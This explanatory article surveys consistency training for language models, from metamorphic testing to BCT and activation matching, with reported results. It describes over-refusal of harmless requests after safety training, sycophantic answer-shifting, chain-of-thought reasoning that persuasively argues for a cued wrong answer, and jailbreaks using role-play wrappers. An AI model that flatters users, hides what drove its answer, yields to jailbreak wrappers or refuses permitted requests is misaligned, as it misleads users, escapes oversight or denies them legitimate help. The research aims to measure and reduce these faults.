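# Training language models to be consistent, and whether consistency still means anything afterwards

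## What is a consistency signal, and why train a model on one?

Consistency training is a set of methods that teach a language model to respond the same way when its prompt changes in a way that shouldn't matter. A language model is a neural network that produces text in reply to a prompt, and a small change of wording or a remark about what the user thinks can alter the reply. Most training compares each reply with a reference answer or a human rating, but consistency training compares the model's replies with one another, so it can run without an answer key.

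Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers Canberra. In a separate conversation, another user asks the same question but adds "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney", and the model answers Sydney. Someone who knows nothing about Australia can tell from the two answers that at least one is wrong, because the same question must get the same answer whoever asks. This rule is a consistency relation, which links a model's answers to related prompts and can be checked without knowing the right answer. The second user's guess is a cue, meaning a feature of the prompt that should not affect the answer. The question is called the clean prompt without the cue and the wrapped prompt with it.

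Several well-known faults of language models are of this kind. Sycophancy is shifting an answer towards what the user appears to believe or want. Framing bias is a shift caused by how a prompt presents a question, such as a different verdict on an operation with "90% survival" than on one with "10% mortality". A jailbreak is a rewording or wrapper, such as a role-play story, that gets a model to comply with a request it refuses when asked plainly. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a sycophantic reply can look perfectly coherent by itself, and that the fault becomes clear only when someone looks at several interactions together.

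### Testing without an answer key

Software engineers ran into this difficulty long before language models existed. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. The term goes back to William Howden's work in 1978. Many programs have no practical oracle, which engineers call the test oracle problem. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a program that computes sines. Most testers could not say offhand whether −0.5365 is the right output for sin(12). But they know that sin(x) = sin(π − x), so they can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and check whether the two outputs match.

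That identity is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how a program's outputs must be related when its inputs are related in a given way. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path through a network. On a large network, it is hard to confirm that a path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the return trip must have the same length, and if the route is split at a point along it, the lengths of the two parts must add up to the whole. Checks like these exposed a bug in the paper's sample program that the original output had not revealed.

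Failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing it. Chen and colleagues note that an output rejected by an automatic program checker is definitely wrong, while an accepted one may still be wrong. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 560,000 tests of 36 relations on three models, using datasets that had answer keys. The relation failed in 18% of tests. In about 27% of tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held, and in about 10% the answer was wrong and the relation failed. By that count, the relations missed nearly three in four wrong answers. Some of these misses come from one task where several answers were acceptable and the researchers had picked one at random as the key, but the pattern remains without that task. In question answering, the two figures were 21% and 3%.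 A model that misunderstands a question tends to misunderstand its paraphrase in the same way.

Violations can also be false alarms. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, reports that only about 62% of the 937 violations the group examined by hand were real faults. In other cases, a paraphrase had changed the meaning, or the two outputs differed but were both acceptable. So for natural language, even the "definitely wrong" half of the rule holds only if the relation is valid for that pair of prompts, and somebody has to judge whether it is.

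### Answers that people cannot grade

The engineers did without an oracle mostly because of cost. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied the method to cases where no person could supply the answer.

Fluri and colleagues used chess as an example of a task where machines already outplay everyone. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and no human can correct its ratings one by one. But an amateur knows that rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the value of a position with no pawns and no castling rights. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared the engine's ratings of their symmetric versions. The ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Differences of more than 0.5 are rare, but each one proves that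 the engine badly misjudged at least one of two equivalent positions.

Forecasts have a different obstacle, since the truth does not exist yet. The rules of probability still apply: the chance that an event happens and the chance that it does not must sum to one. GPT-4 missed that sum by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of question pairs, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo did so on 52.6%. On a harder check, whether four related forecasts obeyed Bayes' rule, GPT-4 showed strong violations in 58.8% of cases. Language models usually draw their replies at random from a range of likely ones, so chance alone could produce some disagreement. To measure that, the researchers asked the identical question four times over, and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations on paraphrased questions. (Both models are long superseded, and the percentages should not be read as a description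 of current ones.)

One test of bail decisions gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real suspects, along with altered versions in which the criminal record was plainly better or worse. In 78 cases the model denied bal to the original suspect but granted it when the record was made worse. Lawyers may disagree about the right decision in any of these cases, but hardly anyone would defend both decisions together.

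### The general form

All of these checks fit one template, which Fluri and colleagues write as

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here f is the model, the x's are inputs, P is a relation between inputs, and Q is a relation between outputs. If P holds for the inputs, Q must hold for the correct answers, so if Q fails for the model's answers, at least one of them is wrong.

The simplest case is invariance, where the answer should stay the same. Let f(x) be the model's answer to a prompt x, and let g be a change to the prompt, such as adding the user's guess about Sydney. Invariance requires f(g(x)) = f(x). Pres and colleagues describe sycophancy as a failure of invariance when the user's stated preference changes.

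Equivariance requires the answer to change in a prescribed way: f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is the matching change to the output. Negating a forecasting question is an example. If a model gives 30% to "Will it rain tomorrow?", it should give 70% to "Will it stay dry tomorrow?", so g negates the question and g′ turns p into 1 − p. (Some relations are neither. The bail check is an ordering: a worse record must not improve the outcome.)

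To train on a relation, a developer needs a number to push down. For invariance, the natural choice is the expected distance between outputs on two versions of a prompt:

L = E[ d(y, y′) ], with y drawn from p(· | x) and y′ drawn from p(· | x′)

Here x and x′ are the clean and wrapped prompts, p(· | x) is the model's probability distribution over replies to x, and d is 0 when two replies agree and larger when they do not. The average is over both the sampled replies and many prompt pairs. Pres and colleagues instead state the same objective as a consistency score to maximise, and allow it to cover any number of related prompts. For an equivariance, d compares g′(y) with y′.

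The choice of d matters because a distance between single sampled answers penalises uncertainty as well as inconsistency. Suppose the model says Canberra with probability 0.9 on the clean prompt and 0.6 on the wrapped one, and otherwise says Sydney. Two sampled answers, one from each prompt, then disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the cue has no effect and the model says Canberra with probability 0.6 on both prompts, the samples disagree more often, with probability 0.48. Training can reduce this distance just by making the model more certain of one answer. Comparing the two probability distributions instead gives a distance of zero whenever the cue has no effect.

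### From test to training signal

A developer can use the number to train a model in several ways. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, adjusting its weights (its internal numerical settings) until it tends to reproduce the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, a scoring rule assigns each a reward, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. A developer can also compare activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a prompt, instead of comparing text, and train the network so that the wrapped prompt produces the same activations as the clean one.

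Consistency training has to specify which answer the model should move toward, which a consistency test can leave open. An inconsistency shows that one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital in one answer and Sydney in another, it can become consistent by giving either city twice, and an objective that rewards only agreement scores both outcomes as perfect. Bias-augmented consistency training, for example, fine-tunes the model to respond to a prompt with a biasing cue as it did to the same prompt without the cue, on the assumption that the response without the cue is better. That response is a frozen target because it comes from the model as it was before training. A moving target is one that the developer recomputes as the model changes, so it can drift along with the model.

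Machine learning researchers were training models for agreement well before they applied the idea to sycophancy. In an older method called consistency regularisation, a classifier learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Training penalises the classifier for changing its prediction when an unlabelled example is slightly altered. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, altered film reviews by translating them into French and back. With only 20 labelled reviews, their classifier reached an error rate of 4.2%, better than the previous best model, which had trained on 25,000. They suggest that the alterations link examples into clusters, and that training for agreement spreads a label from one example to the rest of its cluster, so a cluster with no labelled examples gets no label. On this account, consistency training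 spreads the information in the labels without adding any, which is why the ordinary loss on labelled examples stays in the objective throughout. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) applied a similar method to language models, penalising inconsistent answers to reworded factual queries while keeping the usual language-modelling loss to preserve the model's abilities.

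Consistency signals are attractive for training language models because one relation can generate millions of training pairs that nobody has to label. The relation also applies to questions that people could not grade. Pres and colleagues add that judging whether two responses are consistent is usually much easier than writing the consistent response.

### Agreement with no knowledge behind it

A model that answers "B" to every multiple-choice question will still answer B if we add a user's guess, paraphrase the question, or wrap it in a story. Its distance is exactly zero on each of these invariances, so no further training could reduce it. But the model scores 25% on a four-option exam with evenly spread answers, the same as guessing.

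Something very close to this happened in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026). The goal was to stop a model that reads chest X-rays from changing its yes-or-no answers when a clinician rephrased the question. When the model was trained only on agreement between paraphrases, it learned to say "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance. Adding a term that rewarded correct answers prevented the collapse. The share of questions where a rephrasing flipped the answer then fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, and accuracy stayed roughly level (84.2% before, 82.3% after, on 158 questions). But that term required an answer key, which consistency training was supposed to make unnecessary.

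Checks that test richer relations between answers catch more uninformative models, but not all of them. When the options in a multiple-choice question are shuffled, the correct letter should move with its text, so a model that always answers "B" fails. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question is harder to catch, because it gives the same answer to every paraphrase, its forecasts for an event and its negation sum to one, and it satisfies Bayes' rule. It therefore passes all three of the probability checks that GPT-4 failed.

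Agreement is therefore a measurable proxy for what developers care about, which is a general disposition to answer from the evidence and to refuse what ought to be refused, including in situations that nobody thought to train on. Training on a relation might produce that disposition, or it might produce only surface coherence, which is agreement on the variations that developers trained or tested without the underlying disposition. A model that gives the same answer to every question is a crude example and easy to spot. A model that has learned to ignore the phrase "I think the answer is" but is just as sycophantic in every other way would be much harder to tell from a good one.

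It is also uncertain whether a relation is still useful as a check once a model has trained on it. Fluri and colleagues noted early that developers can train and test against only a finite list of relations, never against consistency in general. The obvious remedy is to keep a relation for testing and never train on it, but how useful this is depends on how improvement on one relation affects the others. As a simple substitute for training, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. Strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on the negation check, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule, though the researchers did not regard the Bayes' rule change as significant. They called the result a small bit of evidence that a gain on one check need not carry over to the rest. It can hardly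 be more than that, since it comes from one prompt and the model's weights did not change.

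## How does training on a model's own unbiased answers reduce sycophancy and framing bias?

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) fine-tunes a model to respond to a prompt containing biasing text the way it responded to the same prompt without that text. Chua, Rees and colleagues introduced the method in March 2024 in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* and tested it on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI chat model.

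Chua and colleagues wanted to fix a problem with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. In principle, people can check those steps for errors. But Miles Turpin and others found in 2023 that a cue can change the reasoning along with the answer. If every worked example in a prompt has the answer "(A)", the model tends to argue for "(A)" on the next question too, without mentioning the pattern. Chua and colleagues call this biased reasoning. Someone who reads only that response can't tell that the model would have argued for another option if the examples had been different.

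### One question, step by step

Take the question about Australia's capital again, this time with four options: (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra, (C) Melbourne and (D) Perth.

1. The developer gives the model the clean prompt and asks it to think step by step. Suppose it replies that Sydney is the largest city but parliament sits in Canberra, so the answer is (B).
2. The developer picks one of the four letters at random, say C, and adds "I think the answer is (C)" to the prompt.
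3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the wrapped prompt, with the whole response from the first step as the text to reproduce.

The procedure doesn't check whether Canberra is correct. If the model had chosen Sydney in the first step, the same training would teach it to choose Sydney whatever the user suggested. BCT removes the effect of the suggestion but doesn't correct the model's other mistakes.

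In symbols, let p₀ be the model before training and p_θ the model during training, with θ standing for its weights. BCT lowers

L = E[ −log p_θ(y | x′) ], with y drawn from p₀(· | x)

where x is the clean prompt and x′ the wrapped one. The target is frozen because p₀ never changes. On average, this loss is lowest when the model's distribution over responses to x′ equals the original distribution over responses to x. So if the original model says Canberra 60% of the time on the clean prompt, about 60% of its sampled targets say Canberra, and the loss is lowest when the model also says Canberra 60% of the time with the cue. BCT therefore avoids the problem with comparing single sampled answers, which rewards a model for becoming more certain.

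The suggested letter in the second step has to be random. Suppose the model gets 80% of the clean four-option questions right. If the user always suggested a wrong option, the target would match the suggestion only about 7% of the time, because the model would have to choose that particular wrong option. An ideal learner would still ignore the suggestion, since the model produced its targets without seeing it. But a real model might learn a simpler rule, to avoid whatever the user suggests, even when the user is right. If the user always suggested the correct option, the target would match 80% of the time, and the model might learn to follow the user instead. With a random letter, the match is 25%, the same as chance, so neither avoiding nor following the suggestion helps the model predict the target.

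### What happened to GPT-3.5

Chua and colleagues built 10,000 training pairs from science and reasoning question sets. Half called for step-by-step reasoning and half for a direct answer. The only cue in training was the user's suggestion, but it appeared in 64 rewordings written by GPT-4 and at different places in the prompt. The researchers also mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own responses, to keep the model from getting worse at following instructions.

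Any further fine-tuning can change a model, so the experiment included a self-training control. This model also learned from its own clean responses, but its training prompts contained no cue. The gap between the control and the BCT model measures the effect of adding the cue to the training prompts. The results are averages over eight runs of each kind of training.

The tests used different sets of questions, and here the cue always pointed to a wrong answer. The main measure is the biased reasoning rate (BRR):

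BRR = P(cued wrong answer | wrapped prompt) − P(same wrong answer | clean prompt)

BRR subtracts the rate measured without the cue because a model sometimes picks the cued answer anyway. GPT-3.5 gave a particular wrong answer 35.5% of the time when a user suggested it and 12.5% of the time when nobody did, so its BRR was 23%. After BCT, it gave the suggested wrong answer 15.6% of the time, and its BRR fell to 3%. Its accuracy on questions with a wrong suggestion rose from 48% to 59%, within a few points of its accuracy without the suggestion.

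The evaluation also included eight cues that were not used in BCT. Two of them don't point to a particular answer, so their rate is how often the model changed its answer.

| Cue | BRR before (%) | Self-training control (%) | After BCT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrong answer planted in the model's earlier turn | 33 | 32 | 25 |
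| Worked example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black square beside the answer in each example, then beside a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Examples in which good bets always happened to win | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of the two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

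The average for the untrained cues fell by 16 points, but it also fell by 5 points in the control. The remaining 11 points seem to come from practice at ignoring a user's suggestion. Surprisingly, BCT also reduced the effect of a black square next to an option well beyond what the control achieved, even though the square contains no opinion. Chua and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in which cues improved most.

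Training with many wordings of the suggestion reduced bias on untrained cues by 37%, compared with 20% for one fixed wording. The number of examples mattered less, and the reduction was still 34% when BCT pairs made up only 2,000 of 100,000 training examples. Training on direct answers alone also reduced bias by 30% when the model later had to reason step by step.

### Where the training did not carry over

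BCT barely reduced the effect of option order. In this test, the model judged which of two texts was better, then judged them again in the opposite order. It changed its verdict 51% of the time before training and 49% after, compared with 48% for the control. Chua and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore. There is also no unbiased version of the prompt whose answer the model could copy, since the two options have to appear in some order.

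Much of framing bias poses the same difficulty. An irrelevant fact or a mark beside an option is easy to delete from a prompt, and BCT reduced the effect of both. But neither "90% survival" nor "10% mortality" is the unbiased wording. A developer could use one of them as the reference or write a third prompt that gives both numbers, but would still have to decide which response the model should copy.

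The training also worked less well against arguments for a wrong answer, where the BRR started at 67%, the highest of any cue, and fell only to 59%. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model copies flawed steps from the argument into its own reasoning, whereas the other cues mostly draw it towards one of the options. Learning to disregard a suggestion such as "I think it's C" may do little to help a model resist plausible arguments for C.

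The result on paraphrases says the most about whether BCT makes a model consistent in general. GPT-4 reworded 600 questions in ten ways each, using slang, typos and irrelevant context. The researchers measured how much the answers to each question varied using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the ten answers that chose option i. Ten identical answers give 0 bits, while seven As, two Bs and a C give 1.16. BCT made GPT-3.5 much harder to sway with a suggestion, but no more consistent when a question was rephrased. The model averaged 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after. The control also reached 1.10, so the small increase probably comes from the extra fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored 0.76 on the same test, which means there was room to improve.

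### Persuasive reasoning for a wrong answer

Some biased reasoning is easy to catch because it contradicts itself. One economics question asked what would produce stronger growth over time. The right answer was investment tax credits, but a cue pointed to a falling stock of capital goods. In one response, GPT-3.5 said a falling stock was unlikely to help growth, then chose it anyway. In another, it argued that a falling stock can indicate that businesses are investing in newer, more efficient technology. The second response is an example of coherent biased reasoning, which is internally consistent and supports the cued answer, even if it starts from false premises.

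BCT reduced coherent biased reasoning as well as the kind with obvious mistakes. The researchers took 971 responses to questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and rated the coherence of the reasoning in the 439 that gave the cued answer, without knowing which model had written each one. Coherent biased reasoning made up 27.2% of all GPT-3.5's responses, 21.9% of the control's and 15.1% of the BCT model's. Incoherent biased reasoning fell less, from 24.1% to 20.8%.

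Chua and colleagues chose MMLU partly because they could not judge many of its answers themselves. Someone in that position who rates one response at a time may reward a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, and training on those ratings would encourage more such arguments. But the same person can compare two responses to one question and see that the model argued for answer C only when the user mentioned C. The researchers argue that this comparison is what matters for faithfulness, since a faithful explanation lets people predict how the model will behave on related questions.

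That is a good argument about faithfulness but not about truth, since a model that gave the same bad reasoning with and without the cue would pass the comparison. BCT also doesn't directly address whether a model acknowledges a cue that still affects it, which is the subject of *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026).

### What GPT-3.5 lost

Training did little harm to general ability. Accuracy on clean questions went from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control scored 61.1%, so the loss doesn't seem to come from the cues. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy with worked examples in the prompt fell from 74% to 71% for both trained models. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, stayed at about 8.4 out of 10.

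The BCT model did worse on tasks where the user wants something that looks like a mistake, such as copying a text exactly, errors included. It scored 45.0%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-3.5 and 49.5% for the control. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to ignore misleading statements from users and so also ignored instructions that only looked misleading. A model trained with 2,000 BCT examples among 100,000 scored 49.9% and kept most of the benefit.

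### Retests on other models

Since then, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) has applied BCT to Google's Gemma and Gemini models, and two groups retested it in 2026. The later results are weaker than the original ones and show side effects that Chua and colleagues did not test for.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) applied BCT to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models from 2024. BCT removed at least three quarters of Gemma's tendency to follow a wrong suggestion. The effect on Llama was smaller, and BCT made practically no difference to how Llama responded to five cues left out of the training.

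The control, self-training without any cue, is also harder to interpret here. On Gemma, it achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction in following the trained cue, while on Llama it made the model follow cues more often. Some of what a model seems to learn about cues may therefore be a side effect of fine-tuning on its own answers, and this side effect varies a lot between models.

This is a loose replication, because the models answered with a single letter and trained on 1,213 questions that always had the suggestion at the front. After this training, Llama followed suggestions at the end of the prompt more than it had before. Placing the training suggestions at four different positions, which is closer to what Chua and colleagues did, made BCT work on both models for suggestions at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the benefit for suggestions at the front.

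Gupta and colleagues also tested correct suggestions, adding them to questions that the model got wrong on its own. Before training, the models often accepted these suggestions. After BCT, Gemma's use of correct suggestions fell about 1.26 times as much as its use of wrong ones. BCT trains a model to match the answer it gives without a suggestion, so the model has to ignore good suggestions along with bad ones. This is a benefit only if the suggestions are worthless, and users sometimes know the answer.

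Using an answer key did not solve this. In one variant, the researchers kept a target when it was correct, replaced a wrong target with the right answer when the hint was correct, and dropped the remaining questions. The model then had examples of accepting good hints and rejecting bad ones, but the effects of good and bad hints still shrank together. This may be because a model has little basis for judging a hint to a question it can't answer. The researchers cite reinforcement learning work by Wang and others (2026), in which models kept the benefit of correct hints after training on hints that were right half the time, with a reward for correct answers. That approach needs an answer key, which BCT was designed to avoid.

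Gupta and colleagues also cite Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training can make already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) used newer models that reason before they answer: Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia. Without training, the models gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time on average. BCT lowered this to 11.2%. The BRR fell by 36% to 72%, depending on the model, compared with 86% for GPT-3.5 on the cue it was trained on.

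BCT against sycophancy also harmed gpt-oss-20b much more than the other models, lowering its scores by 15 to 35 percentage points on each of three tests, which covered graduate-level science, instruction-following and mathematics. A loss that large would outweigh the benefit for almost any use.

Han and colleagues blame the fixed training texts, which they think lead the model to memorise surface patterns. In their alternative, on-policy consistency training, the model being trained writes its own response to the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy of the original model then scores that response as if it followed the clean prompt. For each token, a word or part of a word, training uses the difference

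δₜ = log p_θ(yₜ | earlier tokens, x′) − log p₀(yₜ | earlier tokens, x)

A large positive value means the trained model assigns that token a much higher probability with the cue than the original model did without it, so training lowers that probability. The target remains frozen, as in BCT, but training now corrects the model on text it would write itself. This lowered the average sycophancy rate to 8.1%, and gpt-oss-20b stayed within about 7 points of its original test scores. The method takes more computing because the model has to write new responses throughout training. The comparison comes from the group that proposed the method, so a retest by another group would be useful.

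### Training against changes of wording

If resistance to a user's suggestion doesn't bring resistance to rewording, a developer can train on rewordings directly. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compares several ways of doing this on four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Unlike BCT, all of these methods use correct answers. The models were trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others, which contained kinds of task left out of the training. Each dataset had several human-written templates, which are different ways of turning an example into a prompt.

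Training on many templates is the simplest method, and it transferred best to unseen wordings, at least on the two smallest models. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure overlap with the correct answer. The score with the worst template rose from 0.210 to 0.363 on Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 on Qwen3-0.6B. The larger models gained less, and on Llama-3.1-8B several methods lowered the worst-template score.

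Two other, more elaborate methods rarely improved on this. PPCL adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities differ between templates, which makes it a form of consistency training. On new examples of the training tasks, it produced the most consistent answers across templates of any method for both Llama models. On unseen tasks that advantage disappeared, and the smaller Llama trained with PPCL was less consistent across templates than any other model trained on several templates. CoIN trains the model's internal representations so that rewordings of one example lie close together and different examples lie further apart. This separation was clear when the input included both the prompt and its answer, but it mostly vanished with the prompt alone, which is all the model receives in actual use.

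Some individual models were exceptions, and the researchers did only limited tuning of the two penalties. Still, the penalties worked as intended during training, so weak training can't be the whole explanation. With every method, the gap between the best and worst template remained at 40–57% of performance.

The best way to arrange the templates during training is less settled. A model learns from batches of examples, and each batch produces one combined change to the weights. Sadrieh and Štefánik got the most reliable results with a single template per batch. In a related master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that shuffling everything together was more accurate on three of the four models. According to both works, it is a bad idea to put every wording of an example into the same batch, because the wordings then pull many weights in opposite directions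 and part of the learning cancels out.

The thesis also shows why comparing average scores can miss much of the problem. Suppose a model gets one question right only with the first wording and another only with the second. Both wordings score 50%, so the model looks perfectly robust, although each answer depends on the wording. Sadrieh found that on average 54% of the variation for individual examples came from this kind of interaction between example and template, rather than from some templates being better than others.

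One method aims to reduce the variation per example by changing how the model combines what it learns from different wordings. For each weight, it finds the direction with the strongest total support and averages only the updates from wordings that agree with that direction. This roughly halved the variation on the two small models but lowered accuracy on one of them. It gave no such advantage on the two 8-billion-parameter models, where training adjusted only a small set of added weights.

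Sadrieh counts only examples that a model gets right with at least one wording, since a model that is always wrong would otherwise look perfectly robust. He also examined six questions on which the model still gave different answers to different wordings after ordinary shuffled training. With the new method, the model gave the same answer to every wording on four of the six, but one of those four answers was wrong.

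## Does consistency training stop jailbreaks, and should it match words or activations?

Like sycophancy, a successful jailbreak is a failure of invariance. A model that refuses a harmful request on its own should also refuse it inside a role-play story or in the middle of a long list of harmless requests, because the request is the same.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this view of jailbreaks in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (October 2025). They compared BCT, which trains the model to answer the wrapped prompt as it would the clean one, with a new method that matches activations instead of words.

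Both methods assume the model already behaves well on the clean prompt. They extend its existing behaviour to more prompts, and Irpan and colleagues warn that this could make a model consistently unsafe. The assumption is easier to check for jailbreaks than for sycophancy. A developer has to know Australia's capital to tell whether "Canberra" is a good target, but a refusal is a good target for any request on a list of things the model should refuse. The researchers took harmful requests from the public collection HarmBench, wrapped each one in several ways, and kept only the pairs where the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one. This left between 830 and 1,330 training examples per model. People still had to choose the requests, design the wrappers and set up the filter, so the method needs some supervision, though less than ordinary refusal training.

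### Matching activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split a prompt into tokens and process them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer updates by adding its own output. BCT trains only on the text the model produces, while the new method, activation consistency training (ACT), trains directly on these numbers.

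Irpan and colleagues first used activation patching to check whether matching activations would help. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions and recorded its activations. Then they gave it the same questions with a wrong suggestion added, such as "A math expert usually answers (B)", and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones while it processed the prompt. The model avoided sycophancy 49% of the time without patching, 65% with a single middle layer patched, and 86% with every layer patched. The other 14% may be ordinary mistakes, or cases where the model picked up the suggestion while writing its answer, since the patching stopped at the end of the prompt.

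Patching isn't practical as a defence, because it requires a clean version of every prompt that arrives. ACT tries to train the same effect into the weights by lowering

L = E[ ‖h_θ(x′) − sg(h₀(x))‖² ]

Here h_θ(x′) stands for the activations of the model being trained when it reads the wrapped prompt, and h₀(x) for those of the original model when it reads the clean prompt. The loss is averaged over all layers and all matching tokens. The squared double bars mean the sum of squared differences, so if the clean activations were (1, 2) and the wrapped ones (1.5, 1), the loss would be 0.5² + 1² = 1.25.

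The symbol sg is a stop-gradient, which means the clean activations are treated as a fixed target during training, as in BCT. Without it, training could also reduce the distance by making the clean activations more like the wrapped ones, which might teach the model to comply with the plain request.

The two prompts have different lengths, so the method also needs a rule for which tokens to compare. Training on all positions made the model's behaviour diverge, so Irpan and colleagues used only the longest ending that the two prompts share. If a user writes "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney. What is the capital of Australia?", the shared ending is the whole question. Its activations can still differ from those on the clean prompt, because each token's activations depend on all the text before it. If the user puts the guess last, the prompts may share only the marker that ends them, which leaves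 ACT far fewer tokens to compare. ACT still reduced jailbreaks that add text at the end.

ACT helped much less than the patching results had suggested it would. After training, Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy 64% of the time, an improvement less than half as large as the one from patching every layer.

### Results on Gemma and Gemini

The researchers tested BCT and ACT on four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025, with its step-by-step thinking turned off. They compared both methods with two other kinds of training. The first, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. Here the preferred response was the model's reply to the clean prompt, and the rejected one was its reply to the wrapped prompt. The second was ordinary fine-tuning on "stale" responses from an older model.

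ClearHarm and WildguardTest measured how often jailbreaks succeeded, using wrappers from training as well as new ones. XSTest and WildJailbreak contain harmless requests that look harmful, and measured over-refusal, which is refusing requests the model ought to answer. These are Irpan and colleagues' results for Gemini:

| Training | ClearHarm attacks that succeeded (%) | WildguardTest attacks that succeeded (%) | XSTest requests answered (%) | WildJailbreak requests answered (%) |
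|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Stale responses | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

Before consistency training, 57.5% of attacks worked on the model, and it answered 93.8% of the harmless requests, averaged over each pair of tests. BCT lowered these averages to 5.7% and 75.5%, and ACT lowered them to 38.1% and 88.3%. BCT stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that had worked before, while ACT stopped only about a third, but BCT also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

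The over-refusal tests were small, with 86 prompts in XSTest and 105 in WildJailbreak, so a single prompt changes a score by about one percentage point. ACT's apparent drop could be noise, but BCT's 25-point drop on WildJailbreak is too large to be. Both tests use harmless requests chosen to look suspicious, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. The scores also depend on another model to classify replies as refusals. The researchers agreed with 79% of its verdicts on harmless requests in a sample weighted towards hard cases.

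Some of the over-refusal comes from how the researchers ran the comparison. They picked the training run with the best balance on separate validation tests, and some other BCT runs had fewer refusals but were slightly less safe. They also left out the examples of suspicious-looking but acceptable requests that developers normally mix into safety training. They expect that adding these would fix most of the problem, but they didn't test it.

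ACT worked much better on the older Gemma 2 models than on Gemma 3. On Gemma 2 27B, ACT cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 71.3% to 13.5%, while BCT cut it to 3.5%. On Gemma 3 27B, ACT cut it only from 76.4% to 56.3%, while BCT cut it to 11.0%. The two methods were about equally good against sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues recommend BCT, which is also easier to add to a training pipeline because it doesn't need access to activations. Using both methods on Gemini gave almost the same result as BCT alone, perhaps because the ACT loss had a very small weight.

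### Fresh and stale responses

Both methods use the current model's own behaviour as the target. Irpan and colleagues argue that this avoids two problems with fixed training sets, one of which is specification staleness. If a developer changes its rules on what to refuse, or wants refusals in a different tone, training on old example responses still teaches the model the old policy. With consistency training, the developer can change how the model responds to clean prompts and use its new responses as targets. This benefit follows from how the methods work, but none of the experiments measured it.

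The other problem is capability staleness, where training on responses from an older, weaker model makes a newer one worse. The evidence for this is mixed. In the sycophancy experiments, training Gemini on stale responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo lowered its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4% and made it slightly more sycophantic. BCT kept accuracy at 89.1%.

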